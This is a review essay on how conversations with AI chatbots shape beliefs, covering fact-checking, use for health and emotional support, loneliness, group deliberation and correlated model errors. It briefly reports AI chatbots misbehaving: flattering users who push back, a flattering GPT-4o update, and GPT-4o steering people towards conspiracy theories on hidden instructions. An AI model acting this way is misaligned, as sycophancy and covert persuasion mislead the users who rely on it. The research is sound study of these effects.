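AI fact-checkers have done worse in other tests. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models did poorly at predicting how the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when four leading chatbots were tested in the spring of 2026, nearly 36 percent of their answers to questions about elections contained at least one factual error.

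Correction can also mean confirming a true claim that someone doubts. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. Few other sources tell people that a post is true. Only 11 percent of PolitiFact's verdicts are "true" or "mostly true". Community Notes, the short corrections that X users write and rate, never appear on a post to confirm it, and 3.3 percent of the posts that people asked Grok about displayed a note.

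However, only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. Most people who asked Grok about a post therefore had to take its answer on trust, just as they would have had to with the post itself.

Politics affects which AI people ask and which they believe. Renault and his co-authors found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Grok belongs to Elon Musk, who is active in politics, so people who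 see its name may think they know which side it is on.

### When does a conversation correct, and when does it confirm?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would argue. GPT-4o moved participants about 12 points towards a conspiracy theory or 13 points away from it, depending on a few lines of instructions they never saw. Outside the laboratory, developers write these instructions, and so do the companies and campaigns that build on their models. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can make a model resist bad instructions, but users can't easily tell which models do.

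Users also set the goal by how they ask. Someone who asks "Did NASA fake the moon landings?" wants a verdict, while someone who asks "What are the best signs that NASA faked the moon landings?" wants a list, which a chatbot can fill with accurate but misleading details even if nobody told it to deceive. Starting with a theory may lead to much the same result. In the number puzzle described earlier, GPT-5.1 without special instructions tended to leave people more confident in wrong guesses.

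Asking Grok about a post on X is in some ways a good case for correcting false beliefs, because the question is short and factual and usually concerns a public event on which Grok can find evidence that the user didn't supply. But people are mostly checking what somebody else has said. If Grok rates the post false, it confirms the user's doubt. It challenges a sincere doubter only when it rates the post true, which it does in about half of its clear verdicts. Some users don't want an answer and tag Grok to mock the post's author.

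Participants in the conspiracy experiments signed up for a paid study, and the researchers assigned them a chatbot that argued with them. The results therefore show how such a conversation affects believers who have one, but not how many would start one on their own. If one believer in ten did, and their belief fell by 15 points, the average among all believers would fall by only 1.5 points. Even that estimate may be too high, because people willing to seek out a challenge are probably not the ones to whom the theory matters most. When people in the sycophancy experiments could choose a chatbot, they tended to pick one that agreed with them.

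Researchers could let one group of people who hold a false belief choose among three chatbots, one that agrees, one that argues and one that asks questions, and assign a second group to the same three at random. The first group's choices would show how many people want to be challenged. Comparing the two groups would show whether a challenge works better on people who chose it.

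## Do people consult AI in place of one another?

Researchers chose the conversation partner in most of the experiments described so far, but in ordinary life people choose their own, and very many now choose a chatbot at least some of the time. ChatGPT alone had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Those totals don't show what people ask about, or whether they would otherwise have asked another person.

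### How many people ask, and about what

The most detailed figures come from the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49 percent use chatbots, about half of them daily. The table combines their figures for any use with a breakdown by purpose from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

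| Use of chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Searching for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| News | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Twenty percent of adults use chatbots for medical advice and 10 percent use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Adults under 30 are about two and a half times as likely as those over 65 to ask for medical advice, but ten times as likely to ask for emotional support.

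Health use was higher in a second Pew survey, conducted in June. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34 percent of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Health use may have grown since February, but people also tend to say yes more often to a list of eight reasons than to a single question about medical advice. A quarter of adults said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor.

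*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey by the Reuters Institute, found that 10 percent of people had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Use ranged from 17 percent in the youngest age group to 5 percent in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette notes that use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States. Only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news, and those who used it most for news already followed the news closely. So far, chatbots seem mostly to add to people's other sources of news.

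Developers can see what users type. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and had a model pick out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6 percent qualified. Of these, 27 percent were about health, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about money.

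An earlier study of ChatGPT makes personal use look rarer. OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations, and United Nations University reports that only 1.9 percent of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The university's article treats the idea of AI as a therapist or companion as a myth. But people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day at the time, and 1.9 percent of that is about 48 million. The share of messages also understates the share of people who ask about personal matters, because someone who sends one message about their marriage may send forty about a spreadsheet.

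### Looking up, checking and offloading

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is normal for a partner to read one's texts may want to know what other couples do. They may already think it is wrong and want to see whether the chatbot agrees. Or they may have no view yet and adopt whatever view the answer contains. The message could be the same in each case. OpenAI's usage data cannot separate these cases either, because *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is the largest category of use outside work.

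When people look something up, the main danger is a wrong answer. In *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that an emergency-room doctor diagnosed one of them with gallstones and told him to watch his diet. When he searched for a suitable diet, Google's AI summary described one that would supposedly get rid of the stones, citing a Mayo Clinic article. The article actually called the remedy ineffective and risky.

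Anyone who opened the article could have found the mistake. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 countries, 9 percent of people use chatbots for news, and 4 percent both use them and say they always or often click through to the original story. A little under half of the users therefore say they click through regularly, although people may overstate a habit that reflects well on them.

Checking an existing belief is closer to what Osler does when she asks her partner about the ringing. A third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one how reliable a source is. Such a check is reliable only if the chatbot disagrees when the user is wrong. Anthropic found that Claude flattered users in 18 percent of the guidance conversations in which they pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships. The company reports that Claude Opus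 4.7, which it trained partly on such cases, flattered users about half as often as the previous model when they asked for relationship advice.

*Belief offloading* means letting an AI system do the work of forming a belief that one then holds as one's own. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set three conditions for it:

1. *Uptake.* The person adopts a belief at least partly because of the system's answer, or because of how the answer frames the matter.
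2. *Formation.* The person starts to reason from the belief or act on it.
3. *Integration.* The belief lasts, and goes on guiding the person in other situations.

In one of their examples, someone new to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer keeps shopping there, and gradually both they and other people come to see them as a Waitrose sort of person. Months later, a friend mentions that ALDI is cheaper and that most of their friends shop there. The newcomer would have preferred ALDI but had never compared the two.

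Suppose instead that the newcomer asks for a shop with good prices and decent quality. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is closer but more expensive than ALDI, and the newcomer picks ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues count this as ordinary cognitive offloading, like saving a phone number instead of memorising it, because the newcomer still made the decision after handing over the search. They similarly distinguish offloading a belief from *delegating* an inquiry. Someone delegates an inquiry when, for example, they ask a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decide for themselves.

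People can cross that line without meaning to. A user may ask a chatbot only for help wording a complaint to a partner, and the chatbot may add that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. If the user then picks a fight over this and keeps judging the partner by it, the user has formed a lasting belief about the partner from the remark of a chatbot that had only the complaint as evidence.

The account's formal definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues also write that the first two can be enough and that offloading comes in degrees. A colleague's tip about Waitrose could also meet all three. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a human witness passes on a belief held elsewhere, while an AI system generates one that the user would not have reached alone. That doesn't separate the two very well, since people also hear things from colleagues that they would never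 have thought of themselves. A more practical difference is that a colleague who shops at Waitrose has seen the prices and may have some idea of what the newcomer earns.

It isn't always wrong to rely on beliefs one did not work out oneself, as Hardwig's case for trusting experts implies. Belief offloading is most worrying when people forget where a belief came from, because they then have no reason to reconsider it if the source turns out to be unreliable.

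The paper is conceptual and contains no data, so nobody knows how common belief offloading is. Researchers could measure it by recording what people believe before they consult a chatbot, then asking them a month later what they believe and why. They could then tell some participants that the chatbot now gives a different answer. People who have their own reasons for a belief should be less likely to change their minds than people who rely only on the chatbot.

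### Who would they have asked instead?

A chatbot takes the place of a person only if the user would otherwise have asked someone. Anthropic found that 22 percent of people who asked for guidance mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, since many people would see no reason to mention other support. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom the rest would have asked.

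Some people who consult AI have nobody else to ask. Some users told Claude they came to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites a national study in which only 18.5 percent of American psychiatrists could take a new patient, with a median wait of 67 days for an in-person appointment. Other people have someone to ask but would rather not. In the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 18 percent of adults said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Grohol also describes an experiment in which people disclosed more symptoms of depression and trauma to a computer interviewer than to a human one, even though they knew which was which.

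However, lack of access cannot fully explain why people use chatbots for health. Upper-income adults and college graduates are more likely than others to do so, even though they are the people best able to see a doctor. Americans most often gave speed as their reason.

When a chatbot does take a person's place, something may be lost even if the advice is better. Someone who asks a sister about a rash will probably get a worse answer than a chatbot would give, but the sister then knows that something is wrong and may ask about it next week. She may also remember that the same rash appeared the last time they changed washing powder.

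Most users don't feel that chatbots have displaced contact with other people. Gottfried and colleagues found that few Americans think chatbots affect their personal relationships either way. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people who used ChatGPT or the companion app Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. These users liked that the chatbots were always available and endlessly tolerant, and felt that they complemented human relationships and had benefits of their own. But people have trouble noticing conversations they didn't have, and the researchers did not interview the users' friends.

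Americans are more negative about other people's use of chatbots. When asked about people who turn to chatbots because they are lonely, 39 percent said chatbots do more to hurt them and 19 percent said they do more to help. Among adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, 49 percent said chatbots do more to hurt.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

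The largest controlled test so far is a 2025 trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice). Participants answered questionnaires before and after the four weeks about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

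By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less. Neither change is good evidence of the effect of using a chatbot, because the trial had no group that went without one. People may have socialised less for an unrelated reason, such as the time of year.

The random assignments had modest, mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions looked better than text at first, but that advantage shrank among heavy users.

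The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. Participants chose how much to use it, averaging only a little over five minutes a day, so this finding is a correlation. The companion study, in which OpenAI's researchers analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users, is also correlational. It found signs of dependence among very heavy users, and that a small number of people produced a large share of the most emotional conversations.

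Such a correlation would appear even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are lonely, and 20 percent of lonely users become heavy users, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Then 60 heavy users will be lonely and 70 will not, so about 46 percent of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 28 percent of light users.

Talking to a chatbot could also reduce the time people spend with each other. A student who does so every night from ten until midnight misses the time when their flatmates are in the kitchen, and after a few weeks the flatmates may stop inviting them. Grohol uses the term *social displacement hypothesis* for the general idea that time and feeling invested in an AI companion may weaken human relationships. Both effects can occur in the same person, since spending more evenings alone gives the student more reason to open the app. Chatbots that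 take the user's side in quarrels could add to this by making people less willing to make up.

Shorter experiments have had more encouraging results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with another person, and better than watching YouTube. In a further study, it did so repeatedly over a week. These results don't necessarily conflict with the MIT trial. Loneliness is part of what makes people ring a friend, so someone who feels less lonely after an evening with a chatbot may ring less often and be worse off only months later, which a week-long study is too short to detect.

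Grohol draws on a review of loneliness and social internet use by Nowland and colleagues, who found that going online can help people reconnect with others or withdraw from them, with withdrawal especially likely among those who find company threatening. The average effect across both kinds of user could be near zero even if some improved and others got worse.

To learn whether heavy chatbot use causes isolation or results from it, researchers would have to assign the amount of use. They could recruit people who already use a chatbot for an hour a day and limit half of them to ten minutes a day for six months. If heavy use causes isolation, the limited group should start seeing other people more. If it results from isolation, they should stay just as isolated, and perhaps feel worse without the chatbot's company.

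### Preparing for an argument

People often bring beliefs they form with a chatbot into conversations with other people. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, studied a chatbot that prepared people for such a conversation but did not take part in it. Their 83 participants first spent about five minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an old model, discussing whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One version always agreed with the participant and added a supporting argument. Another always disagreed, and a third gave one argument on each side. Participants then discussed the same question by text with a person.

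That person was a research assistant with a script, who disagreed with every participant for about ten minutes while gradually moving towards consensus. The script kept the discussions comparable, but it also means the study doesn't show how two people who had both prepared with chatbots would get on.

| Chatbot used to prepare | Changed their stated position | Replies to the person that expressed agreement |
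|---|---|---|
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% |

The disagreeing chatbot changed more people's positions than the two-sided one did. Song and colleagues contradict themselves on whether it also changed more than the agreeing one. In their summary table it did, but in their text they report no significant difference. The disagreeing chatbot changed the positions of 16 of 27 people and the agreeing one 9 of 27, which gives a p-value just above 0.05 and so supports the text. They compared positions before and after people used the chatbot, so these changes came from the preparation, not the discussion that followed.

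Oddly, a third of the people whose chatbot only ever agreed with them also changed position. The measure counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, and some people probably answer such a broad question differently the second time. If so, some of the changes in the other groups also mean little.

People who had just talked with an agreeable chatbot expressed agreement more often than anyone else when a person then contradicted them, though one might expect them to be stubborn. Perhaps they had picked up the chatbot's agreeable style, or felt secure enough in their view to concede a point. They also described the other person more in terms of warmth, while those who had argued with a chatbot paid more attention to the quality of the person's reasoning. But the analysis treats 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent evidence, so a few very polite participants could account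 for much of the gap in agreement.

Participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, although they often thought its reasoning was stronger. Given a choice, people would probably prepare with one of the other chatbots.

### When a chatbot joins the group

A chatbot can also take part while people are still forming an opinion together. In a separate experiment that Song and colleagues cite, participants discussed an issue with several chatbots at once instead of with other people, and tended to conform when the chatbots made similar arguments. Copies of one model are not independent sources, so the majority that participants conformed to had little evidence behind it.

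The effect can be more useful when the rest of the group is human. Song and colleagues review work in which a chatbot played devil's advocate during group decisions, which helped members with minority views to be heard and made people feel safer about speaking up. Because the chatbot raised the awkward objection, no member had to risk doing so.

The way a machine talks can change how people treat one another, even when it contributes no arguments. In a 2020 experiment by Margaret Traeger and colleagues, 51 groups of three people played a cooperative game with a small robot. In some groups, the robot made vulnerable remarks, such as admitting to a mistake. People in those groups talked with each other considerably more than people in groups whose robot made neutral remarks or none. The robot followed a script, unlike today's chatbots, so the result shows only that such an effect is possible.

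AI can also edit the messages people send each other. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans discussed gun control online with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, a language model suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase each message, which that person could accept or ignore. The model left the arguments to the people. Their partners rated these conversations more highly and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but opinions on gun policy did not reliably change. By contrast, Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant became more likely to hold the views it suggested.

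### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that works with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement through free and reasoned argument.

1. Each member privately writes down an opinion.
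2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a number of statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The members read the winning draft and write criticisms of it.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members judge the result.

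The third step does not protect minorities by itself. Suppose three members of a group of five prefer a draft that says only that 16-year-olds should vote. The other two prefer a second draft that proposes a trial in local elections, and would accept nothing stronger. The voting rule compares drafts in pairs, so the first draft wins by three votes to two. Any protection for the two has to come from the drafting and the round of criticism. These seem to have protected minorities to some extent, because the researchers found that successful statements respected the majority view while including points from the dissenters.

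Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

A 56 percent preference is narrow, and the human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers paid to write statements. A professional facilitator might have done better. The members also never spoke to each other. They read a statement that a machine had distilled from everyone's opinions, which is probably one reason the process stayed civil, but they could not ask a dissenter what experiences had led to her view.

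The system is also designed to produce statements people will endorse, and it doesn't check whether they are accurate. If all five members wrongly believe that no other country lets 16-year-olds vote, a statement that repeats the mistake could win easily. The lack of checking matters less for questions about values than for questions about facts, but most political questions involve both.

The Habermas Machine has to draft a statement that people who disagree with each other can all accept, and each of them can object before it is final. An agreeable chatbot can also produce a statement its user will endorse, but it needs to satisfy only that one person.

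## Do AI conversations pull a society's beliefs together or apart?

A chatbot has to satisfy only one person at a time, so it can tell different people different things. Over many private conversations, this could leave a society with less in common. But most of these conversations run on a handful of models trained on much the same text, so they could also make people think more alike. Researchers have argued for both outcomes.

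### A world for each user

Pollak and colleagues describe three directions shared reality could take. In one, *atomisation*, communities of belief break up until each person and their chatbot have private standards for what counts as true.

In *paracosm proliferation*, small groups form around their own paracosms, which are elaborate imaginary worlds like those the Brontë children wrote about. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann uses the idea to explain how a religion comes to feel real to its members over months of practice. Pollak and colleagues think chatbots speed up this process because they supply the other side of the conversation, which believers once had to imagine.

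In *cosmopoiesis*, which they find the most hopeful, some new worldviews become widespread enough for laws, markets and culture to reorganise around them. People then regain common standards, or at least a common way of describing their disagreements. This might not be an improvement, since the new standards could be worse.

Pollak and colleagues give no probabilities for these directions. Small groups of the paracosm kind do exist online, where people swap texts about spirals and awakening machines. Some members say their outlook changed in spring 2025, around the time OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but nobody has measured whether the groups grew faster then.

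In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a woman called Maya whose software generates everything she reads, watches and hears. A colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but hers had a narrator who sounded like her favourite voice actor, and she doesn't ask whether it was the same film. That evening she turns down a dinner invitation because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen.

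Words get part of their meaning from shared experiences. Sarkar argues that if all experience became private, people would mean different things by the same words, until each had what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a private language. If AI assistants rewrote every message for its recipient, conversation would still run smoothly, so nobody would notice that people had lost their common ground.

Sarkar acknowledges that Wittgenstein introduced private languages to argue that they are impossible. The weaker claim, that smooth translation can hide misunderstanding, is easier to believe and fits the tangram experiments, in which many people took GPT-5 for a person despite the misunderstandings. But Maya and her colleague can still talk about the disaster, which happened to real climbers regardless of who narrated the film. Sarkar agrees that real events will still reach people, but worries about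 the private assumptions they will bring to them. He also allows that a personalised tutor could work on each user's blind spots and make people harder to fool. Filter Babel is a thought experiment, and he doesn't estimate how likely such a world is.

### The same answers for everyone

For now, two people who ask a chatbot for something original are likely to get much the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a self-help page.

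Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison is too easy, because any two answers to one request share a topic and a format and so will look more alike than answers to different requests. They instead examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of those pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Changing the prompt also made answers more varied.

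Yet when the critics asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team collected human answers, and plenty of people would say "river" too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

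Users can pick up this sameness. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which writers got ideas from a language model. Their stories were rated more creative individually but were more similar to one another. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite another study, which found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. These results concern ideas and wording, and people who write alike may still hold different beliefs.

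### The same mistakes

Similar answers are harmless, even welcome, when they are right, so Kim and colleagues examined whether models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

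Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, models would be expected to share more errors than if they picked at random. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more of their errors with each other than inaccurate models did, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, users should see fewer mistakes, but asking a second chatbot may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

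*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same problem on a specialised subject. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

Shared judgements can also lead to the same people being rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than one in 100 would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 in 100 got none. Some of those were presumably poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected.

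A single company can change the answers many people get at once. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and argue that an update to one of them could shift beliefs across a population in one direction. Suppose one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asks whether to take a daily aspirin. If a new version answers differently, 1.2 million people get the new advice within a week, which could be dangerous or very useful depending on which answer is right. Guingrich and colleagues give no data to support their argument, and an update may not push everyone the same way. For example, an update that makes a model more flattering reinforces the different beliefs its users already hold.

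### A hundred opinions that count as two

A person who hears the same thing from 100 acquaintances will probably believe it. The more often those acquaintances make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

Suppose *n* people each estimate something, and all are equally reliable. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The *effective number* of opinions is the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise:

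effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
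| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The opinions of one chatbot's users can easily be this correlated. Suppose the chatbot and each of 100 users, working alone, would get a yes-or-no question right 80 percent of the time. Each user has a 50 percent chance of repeating the chatbot's answer and otherwise works it out alone. Two users share a source of error only if both repeat the chatbot, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5. The correlation between their answers is therefore 0.25, and the 100 opinions count as about four independent ones. The correlation reaches 0.5 if each user has about a 71 percent chance of repeating the chatbot.

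The majority is then wrong nearly every time the chatbot is. In those cases, about 50 users repeat its mistake and ten of the others get it wrong on their own, so the wrong answer wins by about 60 votes to 40. This happens about one time in five, whereas a majority of 100 independent users would almost never be wrong. Anyone who knew which 50 users had thought for themselves could count only their votes, but people rarely mention that an opinion came from a chatbot, and may not remember that it did.

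Nobody seems to have measured this correlation among human users, but researchers have measured it among models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

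Groups of ten people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. That comparison probably favours people, because Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators had given it.

Results for other tasks are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly is closer to many people consulting the same chatbot. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found that 16 votes from a single model provided only as much evidence as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

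### Giving up too early

Early agreement can also stop people from collecting the evidence that would show they were wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated scientists who each test whichever option currently looks best and share their results with their neighbours in a network.

Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one, unknown to doctors, works 60 percent of the time. A doctor tries the new treatment on ten patients and three or fewer recover, which happens by chance about 5 percent of the time. If every doctor hears this and goes back to the old treatment, nobody will learn that the new one is better. If only two colleagues hear, other doctors keep testing the new treatment and find out that it works better. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected communities settled on an answer sooner than sparsely connected ones but were more often wrong.

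He compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers and didn't return to it for decades.

A chatbot that gives every doctor the same summary of the evidence would connect them all. But Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that Zollman's result holds only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the options are hard to tell apart. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can protect a community by continuing to test unpopular ideas. By that logic, a flattering chatbot might help research by encouraging people whose colleagues think they are wasting their time.

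### Learning from people it has already influenced

In these models, the scientists at least keep learning from the world. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that learns from its users while they learn from it. They use *lock-in* to mean that a belief becomes dominant and almost impossible to dislodge. Their mathematical model repeats four steps.

1. Each user makes a noisy measurement of some quantity and adds it to their earlier ones.
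2. The AI pools the users' current estimates. It counts each user's confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its face value.
3. Each user combines the AI's estimate, counted at a fraction λ₂, with their own measurements.
4. The AI pools the users' estimates again, without allowing for its own influence on them.

Users therefore hear their own evidence back and count it as new. With 100 users, each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. The outcome depends on whether this multiplier is above or below 1. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so the repeated evidence loses weight and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If both are 0.2, the multiplier is 4. The weight of the earliest evidence then grows exponentially while new measurements add only a little each time, so everyone becomes certain of a value that no later measurement can change.

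Qiu and colleagues prove that above the boundary, the shared estimate never reaches the truth. It may still come close, because pooling 100 people's early measurements removes much of the error. The greater danger is that the early measurements all share the same error, or that the world changes later. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less when it pools more opinions, which would keep the multiplier down, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

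In one simulation, 100 copies of a small GPT model gave opinions on four questions from a debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On every question, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, since one model played every part and the copies received no new facts.

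Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT's models on a site offering free access. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't yet know why variety dropped. Messages are also an indirect sign of belief, since a person may ask about fewer topics without changing their mind on any.

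One part of the loop does exist. Pollak and colleagues mention academics who invented an eye disease in 2024 and posted two obviously fake papers about it. Chatbots later described the disease as real to people who asked for medical information.

### Could convergence be good news?

Some writers welcome the prospect of chatbots giving everyone similar answers, because they think social media has driven people apart. John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reports a test in which all of the most widely used chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok steered people towards the centre-right, which would still moderate someone on the far right. According to ZN Consulting's *Can AI save democracy*, the philosopher Dan Williams calls social media "democratising",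 because it moved power from experts to the crowd, and chatbots "technocratising".

Burn-Murdoch worked from existing survey answers, so his result shows the direction in which chatbots influence opinions but not how much anyone's opinion changes. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six models, while a control group talked about travel. They compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the same proposals in small groups.

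The chatbots moved average opinion in broadly the same direction as deliberation had, and the six models had very similar effects, which supports the optimists. But people's views did not end up closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but it was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion rose by about 0.1, though not reliably more than in the control group. The average can shift without the gap narrowing if everyone moves by the same amount. Perhaps deliberation narrows the gap because people meet someone from the other side, which doesn't happen in a private chat.

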